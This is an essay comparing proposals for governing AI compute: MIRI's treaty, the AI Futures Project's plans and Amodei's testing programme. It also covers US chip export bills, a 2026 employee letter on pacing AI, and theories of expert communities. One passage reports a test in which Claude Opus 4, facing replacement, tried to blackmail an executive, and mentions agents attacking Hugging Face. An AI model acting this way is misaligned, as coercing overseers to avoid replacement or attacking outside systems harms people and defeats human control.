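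Under MIRI's treaty, the company would break the law after seven hours of training. Under the AI Futures Project's shares, it could use 5,000 of its chips for the run, which would then take about 19 months. Amodei's testing law would let it train for the 29 days and then require it to pass outside tests, although the speed limits he now wants might slow the company before then.

All three plans would put outside auditors inside AI companies. The auditors could have the same access under each plan, but they would check different things. MIRI's would look for forbidden research, the AI Futures Project's would check what the chips were doing, and Amodei's would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises.

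### Inspectors in exchange for chips

Suppose China offered to open its data centres to foreign inspectors if the United States resumed chip sales. Suppose also that its first order was for Blackwell chips with the combined computing power of 100,000 H100s. Washington now normally blocks sales of Blackwell chips to China.

The inspectors could count chips from the first day, but they could not yet prove how the chips had been used. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin School, finds that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, so the chips could arrive years before inspectors can verify their use. One scheme would require new single-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, to run confidential checks.

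**Under MIRI's treaty**, China would get its chips, because members are normally allowed to buy them. In return it would have to do far more than admit visitors. It would stop training above 10²⁴ FLOP, register every cluster larger than 16 H100s, restrict research and let inspectors into its chip factories, including those that supply Huawei. The United States would accept the same terms, so Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres. Washington could still block sales of chipmaking machines, because those sales need its consent on the council.

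The danger in MIRI's plan is that China might seize the chips and expel the inspectors. Chips equal to 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days, so other governments would have less than a month to respond. The United States would pose the same risk with its larger stock, as Beijing would surely point out. For this reason, the draft lets the council cap yearly production of AI chips.

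Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route to the treaty that begins with transparency and confidence-building. China's offer could be an early stage. But if the chips came before the ban on large training runs, the exchange would increase the compute available for the training MIRI wants to stop.

**Under the AI Futures Project's plans**, the answer would depend on the stage. The domestic rules don't require China's cooperation, so Washington could decline the offer and still slow its own companies. If Washington wanted Plan A, the offer would be a natural way to start negotiations. Rodriguez and Cox's summary lists "enforcing or repealing export controls" among the useful policies, which could allow a sale.

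A weakness of a rule based on shares is that it does not cap the total. With 100,000 more chips, Chinese companies could use 5,000 more to improve their models. With a million more, they could use 50,000, enough to finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days. The shares would also give companies a reason to hide chips. A laboratory that declared 100,000 chips and concealed 5,000 would double the compute it could use for stronger models. Inspectors would need a good inventory of China's existing chips to apply the percentages reliably, and Washington would probably want the new chips limited to inference before they were shipped.

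**Under Amodei's programme**, the answer would be to welcome inspections of China's data centres but still refuse to supply it with chips. He wants coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic likewise says the task for democracies is largely to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The coalition is open to new members, but China would not qualify just by opening its data centres. It would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards such as subjecting autonomous weapons to courts or other legal oversight.

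This leaves Amodei's negotiators without the concession that China asked for. They could offer China access to American evaluators' findings or a limit on the speed of American companies. But Amodei wants that limit anyway, and China has little reason to give something up in return for a step that the United States plans to take for its own sake. His bargaining position is strongest if Beijing is worried about losing control of AI and would accept inspections for its own safety, and weakest if Beijing mainly wants chips.

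IFP recommends that the American government use its existing AI dialogue with China, without waiting for an answer to the offer, to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The negotiators could develop and test the verification equipment while they argued about sales.

### Too weak, too strong

Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and this objection applies to MIRI's treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to sign in 2025, but expect that to change if leaders come to understand the risk. Other critics fear that the treaty would help authoritarian governments by concentrating chips in known places and tracking researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse those powers, but reply that superintelligence built on the present course might leave one to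 ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

A critic could also call the treaty too weak because it doesn't destroy the chips. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could keep using current AI, and they rely on inspectors to notice a breakout in time.

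Readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* have disagreed about how tightly to restrict algorithmic progress. One commenter on its announcement objected that researchers could discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A would let them publish it. The commenter wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Kokotajlo's side replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress and that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but added that Plan S, a stricter alternative in the scenario, "might even be better". Another reader would rather restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years.

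Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan asks far too much of governments. He objects to placing Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, each within the rival's reach, as though the host countries had no say. He also doubts that vulnerable data centres would keep the peace. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack and strike back, but a government that expected to lose its data centres might use or seize compute first, perhaps after a false alarm.

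The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* finds a different gap in Plan A, which explains at length how governments would see all compute and threaten each other's, but has almost nothing on how they would make decisions together. MIRI's council at least has a voting rule, though the council deadlocks whenever its two members disagree.

Some people worry that Plan A's chip rules would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules to American controls on addictive medicines. It guesses that the paperwork would raise chip prices by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. The comparison with medicine controls works best for factories and large cloud companies, and is less informative about inspectors who examine what people compute.

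MIRI argues, against Amodei, that tests cannot make superintelligence safe when nobody, including regulators, knows how to align it with human values. In 2025 Scher and colleagues listed "race ahead while slowing opponents" among the strategies they reject, citing an earlier Amodei essay. Amodei has since called for slower progress, which partly answers the complaint. Scher and colleagues also reject a plan they associate with Anthropic, in which AI systems do the safety research during a short pause. They call it an irresponsible gamble. Amodei writes that critics on the other side accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators.

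China's conduct in late 2026 is most relevant to Amodei's third step, because he wants talks and export controls at the same time. In September, with chip controls in force, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. In November China's foreign ministry condemned the new limits on rented chips and promised countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump. Although the ministry was responding to the Commerce Department, its complaint was about the combination Amodei recommends. China may be willing to talk about safety under export controls, but it gives up very little by agreeing to a hotline and would give up far more by accepting inspections that exposed its chips to Washington.

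## What the camps have supported together, and where they split

No government has adopted any of the three plans, but members of different camps worked together twice in 2026. Some backed three export-control bills in Congress, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed an open letter about slowing AI development. The bills would restrict US exports without limiting American developers. The letter's signatories wanted a way to slow developers everywhere, and did not mention chips.

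### The coalition behind three chip bills

The Chip Security Act would make exporters track their chips, the AI Overwatch Act would limit sales of the best chips to China, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict chipmaking machines. Each has sponsors from both parties. Huizenga and Foster lead the Chip Security Act in the House, and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads it in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Senate's AI Overwatch Act with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Two Republicans and a Democrat sponsor the Match Act in the Senate, according to an opinion article published by Fox News. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved AI Overwatch 42 to 2, Kasanmascheff reports.

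The sponsors mostly talk about China. Banks described "an AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" and promised continued American dominance (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Warren called chip sales to China "bad in the short run and worse in the long run". She also met Amodei in February and said afterwards that they had discussed AI safety as well as keeping advanced chips in the United States, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

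Two safety groups joined the effort. Rocco announced in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy non-profit, had endorsed all three bills. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund endorsed the Chip Security Act. Its parent organisation is best known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the fund's endorsement focused on smuggled chips used for Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. Both groups based their arguments on rivalry with China, and neither mentioned the risk of an American company losing control of its own model.

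It is hard to tell whether the safety groups were stating their main reason or choosing words to persuade Congress. Safety groups and national-security groups overlap in any case. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a former undersecretary of the Army. In 2025 he and several former National Security Council officials signed a letter supporting an earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, according to the group's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*.

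Conservative groups also supported the three bills. American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote to House leaders in August 2026, and FDD Action endorsed the Senate's AI Overwatch Act. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology backed the Chip Security Act, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). Such companies could gain business from a tracking law.

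Anthropic supported all three bills and made a small sacrifice for them. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, asked Congress in September to remove them from the defence bill. Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by leaving the association. The bills would cost Anthropic little, since it buys chips and does not sell them, and any limit on Chinese purchases could leave more for American buyers. But Anthropic had argued for such limits for years before the bills existed.

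The groups that want a halt are missing from this coalition. PauseAI, MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, appear to have taken no public position on the three bills, though the brief searches behind this finding, made in December 2026, could have missed a statement.

Pause advocates have been silent on the bills, but they do not oppose governing hardware. In *Vision Into Action* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate to give the Bureau of Industry and Security money to develop governance mechanisms on chips. James Petrie, one of flexHEG's designers, was working for the institute in 2025 when he discussed the security of location checks with AI Frontiers. A pause advocate could reasonably hesitate over the bills because they would produce a partial record of exported chips and antagonise the government whose signature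 a treaty most needs.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have also moved away from what some pause advocates want. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm defends the bill by arguing that it forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the law as requiring them. A chipmaker could still add one, and a later Congress could demand it. Al Ramiah and colleagues want limits inside the hardware as part of a global halt. The bill is acceptable to cloud companies because it explicitly does not require the feature that this part of the pause camp cares about most.

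### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

The House passed its version of the defence bill without comparable measures, while the Senate's version included all three. In August the White House and the technology industry opposed the measures, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). White House officials later helped draft the bills, but The Korea Times reported in November that they had not endorsed them.

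Scrutiny of Nvidia's export compliance revived the effort that month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe licensing records that Mast released on 19 November. By May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips were as powerful as the H200, they would exceed Epoch AI's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

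Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat due to replace him in January, both said they supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed, according to Eastland's anonymous sources.

As of 4 December 2026, none of the three bills was law. Negotiators had not published the final defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president had to sign. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so its chances looked good. On the morning of Scott's approval, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*.

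Lau and colleagues described a draft of the AI Overwatch Act that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Eastland reported a ban of at least 18 months. The act's supporters had suffered a defeat in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got the GAIN AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. The GAIN act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips.

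### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time".

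The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, counted 1,224 signatures and reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

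The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. A count made soon after publication, with workforce sizes taken from LinkedIn, gives a rough idea of the letter's reach.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
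| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatures show that the request had support among senior researchers at competing companies. They do not show how widespread that support was, because nobody asked a random sample, and people who did not sign may have disagreed, never seen the letter or preferred not to put their names to it.

The letter leaves out what the tools would be, who would control them and what would justify using them. It does not mention compute, although most known ways of checking whether a rival has slowed down involve its data centres. Mowshowitz thinks this vagueness was wise because it let people sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to act. The vagueness also makes it hard to say what they agreed to build.

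The policy analyst Tim Fist would begin with transparency, government expertise and better enforcement of chip export controls. He therefore reads a request for international cooperation as a reason to tighten enforcement of those controls, which China objects to. Mowshowitz agrees with Fist's starting steps but warns against stopping there, because diplomacy takes time.

MIRI's Nate Soares welcomed the letter but called it "softpedaling". He wanted the signatories to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". He also objected to the idea that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving system. Mowshowitz liked the stronger wording but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

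The signatories wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon be needed. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted to start with domestic transparency about training and internal use of models, then build the means to verify an international agreement, though he thought one might never be necessary. Another OpenAI employee, who signed as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause.

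Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network spoke to many signatories and concluded that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Wildeford said they wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party. Amodei went further in September and called for companies to slow down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Yet OpenAI and Google belong to the trade association that fought the chip bills. The association says its members broadly agree that the bills should not advance, but this does not establish each company's position. Still, OpenAI can support unspecified tools for pacing AI while paying dues to a group that opposes specific legislation on tracking chips.

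### Chips as a concession to China

Supporters of the three bills disagree with several safety proposals about whether Washington should ever trade chips for promises from Beijing. The August letter from conservative groups, published in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, described advanced compute as a source of economic advantages that "we should not trade away". Democratic senator Mark Warner condemned President Trump's approval of H200 sales as part of a "haphazard and transactional approach to export policy" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, 2025).

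The H20 had already become a bargaining tool in 2025, The Decoder reported in *Former officials say Nvidia's H20 chip will aid China's military AI*. Former officials called the decision to let sales resume "a strategic misstep". Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that for years both parties agreed that restricting China's access to the best chips was essential, until the Trump administration upended that agreement. Many lawmakers now want to write the controls into law because they no longer trust the president to keep them.

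Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also doubts the value of the trade, but on the grounds that chip and hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The value of a concession depends on what the other side would give up for it. Chinese developers say they badly want American chips, so this concession has some value now, but it will have less if Huawei catches up.

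Anthropic's view that the American lead provides leverage also came up in May 2026, when Axios reported the argument that a US–China protocol on AI safety was possible only because the United States was ahead. A Commerce Department analysis at the time put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind American models. On that view, selling chips to China would give up the advantage that made it willing to negotiate.

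Pause advocates need an international agreement, so they have more reason to keep chip sales available as a concession. MIRI's proposed treaty would allow such sales between members. If the AI Overwatch Act passed with an 18-month ban, a president negotiating during that period could still offer H200s but not Blackwell chips. Under a permanent ban, Congress would decide whether the best chips could be sold.

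### Whether the rules apply at home

The three bills would put no new requirements on American developers, which national-lead advocates consider an advantage. Conditional-scaling advocates have to seek domestic rules separately.

In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), the Anthropic co-founder argued before a House committee on China that the United States had to both win the race and make AI safe. He asked for stronger chip controls and more federal testing. He reported that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to several models. DeepSeek's updated R1 refused 4 of them, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12.

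Clark also described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that it would soon be replaced. In some scenarios it tried to blackmail the executive responsible, and models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested. Clark concluded, "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

The refusal figures give some support for that claim about misuse, although the Claude models still answered about half the questions. The blackmail experiment doesn't support it, because American and other models alike showed the behaviour. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Clark's case for restricting China's chips may still be sound, but nobody had shown that American companies could manage these risks at home.

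Lawmakers find it harder to agree on domestic rules. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act together. Trahan has since revised it to require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. But a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation has members from both parties, who say they want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

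In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a much stricter domestic rule, the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on safety, jobs and the environment. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders' office presents the bill as a way to slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up".

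According to the forum post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill would also ban exports of advanced chips to any country without laws that protect people from AI's existential risks and protect workers and the environment. The ban would cover China, but also any American ally without such laws. A banned country could regain access by passing them, whereas under the three export controls in the defence bill, a country's status matters more than its safety rules.

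Under the moratorium, a company that already had 100,000 H100s could still finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP every month, but it could not grow as fast. This would help a later treaty by leaving fewer new sites to inspect.

VTDigger's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production* (2026) reports that Warner said a data-centre moratorium "would be idiocy", and that critics in both parties thought it would disarm the United States in a race with China. Warner opposed the H200 sales and wrote the Secure AI Act on testing frontier models. He therefore supports restricting chip exports and testing models at home, but rejects a limit on American compute. Anthropic takes much the same position.

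### Opponents of hardware controls

Other opponents reject all or nearly all controls on chips. The trade association that Anthropic left argued that all three bills would weaken American companies in world markets, and called the 18-month period in the AI Overwatch Act "an eternity". O'Bagy, of the technology trade group TechNet, warned that location tracking could raise costs and create privacy and security problems. She also made the familiar argument that new export controls could speed up China's push for self-sufficiency.

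At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Senator Banks, who had sponsored the GAIN AI Act, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. Nvidia already imposes location checks on some customers, so its remaining objection is more about losing sales than about whether tracking works.

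The security objection does not depend on sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device promoted by the Clinton administration in the 1990s that let the government decrypt calls. An AT&T researcher exposed a major flaw in the chip in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

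The comparison with the Clipper chip fits some hardware mechanisms better than others. A location ping gives nobody access to the owner's data, and the Chip Security Act does not require one. An operating licence or a guarantee processor is much closer, because a flaw in it could affect every machine that carries it. The pause camp has the most use for such hardware, so it would have to answer this objection more fully than supporters of the current bill.

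Advocates of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a different objection to compute governance. Open models have wide support in the industry. According to Axios, Anthropic was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting them. Someone can support open models without opposing a chip registry, which would not affect what developers publish. But a training ceiling would prevent new open models above the limit, and a law letting the government reverse a release would be nearly useless once the weights were public.

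## Does a shared instrument make a common policy enterprise?

Supporters of compute governance agree about tools more readily than about aims. Peter Haas's wording can be read either way on whether this gives them what he called a common policy enterprise.

### Haas's definition

Haas (1992), in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. He wanted to explain how governments come to cooperate on problems that their own officials do not understand well, such as avoiding nuclear war or protecting the ozone layer. In these cases a government may not know what its interests are, and experts who can trace causes and effects help it work them out. Members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

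1. principled beliefs, the values that give them a reason to act
2. causal beliefs, an account of what produces the problem and which policies would lead to which results
3. notions of validity, the standards they use among themselves to decide whether a claim is sound
4. a common policy enterprise, "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems", which they pursue presumably because they think it will improve human welfare

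Haas used principled and causal beliefs to tell epistemic communities from other groups that take part in making policy.

| | Causal beliefs shared | Causal beliefs not shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Principled beliefs shared** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **Principled beliefs not shared** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and their coalitions |

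In this scheme, economists as a whole are a profession because they share methods but not values. Keynesians could be an epistemic community because they also share a view of what economic policy should do. Compute specialists look more like economists as a whole. They use the same FLOP counts and supply-chain figures, but Sastry and colleagues could not agree which of their own example policies were desirable.

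Haas also expected members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the policy debate if an anomaly undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, infers from this that shared causal beliefs and shared notions of validity are the two criteria Haas would not give up. She also found 638 works from 54 disciplines that cite his article. Few of them check a group against all four criteria, and most use the term for any experts who advise a government. Compute specialists are an epistemic community in that sense, as is almost everyone who testifies before a legislature.

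### A loose and a strict reading

Under a loose definition, people share a policy enterprise if they apply the same practices to the same problems, even if their goals differ. A strict definition also requires a shared purpose.

The wording of Haas's definition favours the loose reading. He defines the enterprise as a set of practices, and mentions human welfare only in a clause that begins with "presumably". He also lists principled beliefs separately, so including shared values in the enterprise would make one criterion repeat another. While preparing their volume, Haas and his contributors discussed saying that members have a policy project that draws on shared values. He left that phrase out of the formal definition, though he thought it captured something related.

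The rest of the article supports the strict reading. Fifteen pages after the definition, Haas explains the common policy enterprise as "common interests". He later says that members' solidarity comes partly from a belief in "promoting collective betterment" and partly from a shared reluctance to take up agendas outside their common enterprise. People who merely follow the same procedures would have neither that belief nor that reluctance.

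In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) gives another reason to be strict. She objects to folding epistemic communities into the broader category of "communities of practice", which Emanuel Adler and Vincent Pouliot use for knowledgeable people who act in similar, patterned ways. Members of such a community may have no shared motive or policy goal, and may not know that they belong to one. If common practices were enough for a policy enterprise, it would be hard to distinguish Haas's experts from these people. A customs officer looking for smuggled servers and a treaty inspector looking for a forbidden training run might scan the same chips in the same way.

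The strict reading is hard to apply because it is unclear how general the shared purpose may be. All three camps say they want to prevent disasters from AI, and if that is enough, nearly everyone who works on AI policy belongs to one enterprise. If members must agree on the outcome they want, few real communities would qualify. A workable standard is that the purpose must be specific enough to settle arguments about how to use the tool. Preventing disasters is too general a purpose, because people who share it can still disagree about whether an inspector who finds a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP should ask for test results or end the run.

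Even on the loose reading, the three camps would not be an epistemic community, since a common policy enterprise is only one of Haas's four criteria. When governments around the Mediterranean tried to control pollution, several groups of natural scientists worked with a community of ecologists but shared only some of their causal beliefs and policy concerns. Haas calls these groups allies, not members. *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), the concluding article of the same journal issue, adds that the ecologists' programme was rich enough for other groups to gain from supporting it. Compute governance may work similarly, with a small group of hardware specialists designing tools that each camp expects to gain from.

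### The arms controllers

The closest precedent is the American nuclear arms control community of the 1950s and 1960s. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that this community developed the ideas behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. With no nuclear war to learn from, leaders depended on the experts' theories and models. The US government adopted some of the community's ideas as its negotiating position, and they spread to the Soviet Union. Adler found that the community consisted of several factions that shared common ground against intellectual and policy rivals. He took this as evidence on how much coherence an epistemic community needs.

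The early arms control community included economists, physicists, political scientists and military strategists, many of them at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation close to the US Air Force. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, published one of its founding texts in 1961. They argued that enemies have a common interest in making war less likely, and can cooperate on weapons without settling their quarrel. This put them at odds with people who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons by treaty and with people who wanted the United States to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

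*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts the aims people have had for arms control agreements into three categories. These match the three compute camps surprisingly well, though they are not Adler's categories.

Disarmament advocates blamed war on the military, the arms industry and the habits of thought these encourage. They supported limited treaties as steps towards eliminating the weapons, much as a pause advocate might support a chip registry as a step towards a halt.

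People who wanted stability blamed war on particular weapons, above all those that reward whoever strikes first. They, including Schelling and Halperin, wanted to restrict such weapons and keep the ones that deter an attack. Conditional scaling similarly allows some parts of a technology and restricts others. But stability advocates tended to want a complete and permanent solution, whereas many supporters of responsible scaling expect to revise their rules as they learn.

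People who wanted advantage blamed war on aggressive states. They wanted agreements that would restrict those states more than their own, as national-lead advocates do with chips. The article places Donald Brennan, who edited a well-known collection on arms control in 1961, in this tradition.

The arms controllers agreed that a government whose missiles or bombers could not survive an attack would be tempted to fire first, and that both superpowers would be safer if neither felt that temptation. They disagreed over missile defence. Most wanted to limit it because they thought a country able to shoot down incoming missiles would threaten its rival's ability to retaliate. Brennan thought it perverse to leave one's own population exposed on purpose, and made "MAD" the mocking abbreviation for mutual assured destruction. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist whose work on vulnerable bombers had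 shaped the field, publicly defended an American missile defence system in 1969, the year the Senate split evenly over it.

The treaty still passed in 1972, by 88 votes to 2. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that President Nixon's administration succeeded by combining all three aims, and that such agreements can win support from people with different timetables because some benefit soon and others later. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 to build missile defences.

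Adler, a contributor to Haas's own volume, counted the arms controllers as an epistemic community even though they were divided over aims. But they shared a theory of how nuclear war might start, and all the factions used it to argue about the same danger. The theory also implied that both sides should accept limits. When Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, told the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967 that missile defences would speed up the arms race, Kosygin rejected the argument. Five years later his government signed a treaty that bound both countries equally. The three chip bills in Congress would bind only exporters and their foreign customers, and Chinese officials seem unlikely to come to see them as in their own interest.

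Some historians and officials would take a less generous view of arms control. Ford's *A Four-Faction Heuristic “WXYZ” Model for Exploring US Arms Control* treats American arms control politics as competition, coalition building and bargaining among four factions, while warning that any such model simplifies. On that view, arms control was always a series of deals that enough factions could accept, rather than a single enterprise. People who work on AI tend to prefer Adler's version. A forum post recommending his *The emergence of cooperation* likens the scientists and strategists he describes to the effective altruism community, many of whose members worry about AI risk. A commenter had already used Adler's work to draw lessons for governing military AI.

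### Cohesion as a matter of degree

Cross argues that epistemic communities vary in strength, so she would ask how strong a community the compute camps form, not whether they are one. In her account, strength depends largely on professionalism and internal cohesion. Experts who know one another, share standards and present a common position persuade governments more easily. Enough social cohesion can even help them get past an initial disagreement about substance.

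The hardware specialists have some of this cohesion. They cite one another's estimates and contribute to one another's proposals, and several have moved between research institutes, advocacy groups and government. But they disagree about what governments should do with the hardware. Under Haas's framework, that means they fail to meet one of the criteria. Cross would treat it as a weakness, and would expect the group to have more influence where it agrees, such as on whether a location check works, than on whether governments should halt training.

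Cross also says that experts lose authority if their policy goals come from something other than their knowledge. Ronald Krebs, a critic she discusses, asks whether members of these networks merely reflect their own careers, national cultures or strategic interests. National-lead advocates are especially exposed to this criticism. An engineer's knowledge of chips can show that a rule would slow Chinese developers, but the belief that China should be slowed comes from elsewhere. Pause advocates' case for a halt likewise rests on beliefs about superintelligence that knowledge of chips does not supply.

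### Agreement without shared ends

Three other ideas, from law, political science and economics, describe people who support the same policy for different reasons. They lead to different expectations about how long the support will last.

In a 1995 article, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called incompletely theorised agreements. Judges on the same court often agree on who should win, and on a narrow reason for it, while holding incompatible theories of justice that they can leave out of the judgment. In one of his examples from outside the courts, people agree on protecting endangered species although some care about nature for its own sake, some about ecological stability and some about medicines that scientists might find in obscure plants. Such agreements let people cooperate without giving up their deepest beliefs, but people who have never discussed their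 reasons may be surprised when a new case divides them.

*Bridging the Gap* (2021), by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that researchers who concentrate on harms AI is already causing and researchers who concentrate on its long-term risks, who often seemed to be rivals, cooperate on selected policies that served both groups while keeping their own views. This is the most flattering description of the compute camps, but it suits them less well than the groups it was written for. A pause advocate wants to prevent what a national-lead advocate wants to achieve, whereas someone who works on biased hiring software does not usually oppose the goals of someone working on long-term risk.

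Sunstein also noticed the opposite case, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires, as often happens with constitutions. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is an example, since its signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow AI research but not on when or how. Supporters of the chip registry agree on a particular measure without sharing a theory. Compute governance therefore has agreement on both a principle and a set of tools, but among different people.

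The political scientist Paul Sabatier developed the idea of advocacy coalitions in the 1980s. He saw policy in any field as a contest between coalitions of officials, researchers, campaigners and journalists who share beliefs and coordinate over a decade or more. He arranged their beliefs in three layers. The deepest layer contains basic values, which hardly ever change. The middle layer contains beliefs about the particular field, such as whose welfare counts, how serious the problem is and what causes it. The outer layer contains details such as budgets and administrative rules, where people compromise most easily. In his scheme, allies agree on the middle layer and argue about the details.

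The compute camps do almost the reverse: they can agree on a detail such as how to register a chip while disagreeing about whose welfare counts and what the problem is. Sabatier would probably see three coalitions that sometimes cooperate. Dunlop points out that Haas's framework has no such layers and does not say which shared beliefs matter most, so it is less useful for predicting what a group will give up when its members disagree.

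The economist Bruce Yandle gave the least flattering description of groups that back the same policy for different reasons in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists openly supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it. The two groups did not need to like each other or even meet.

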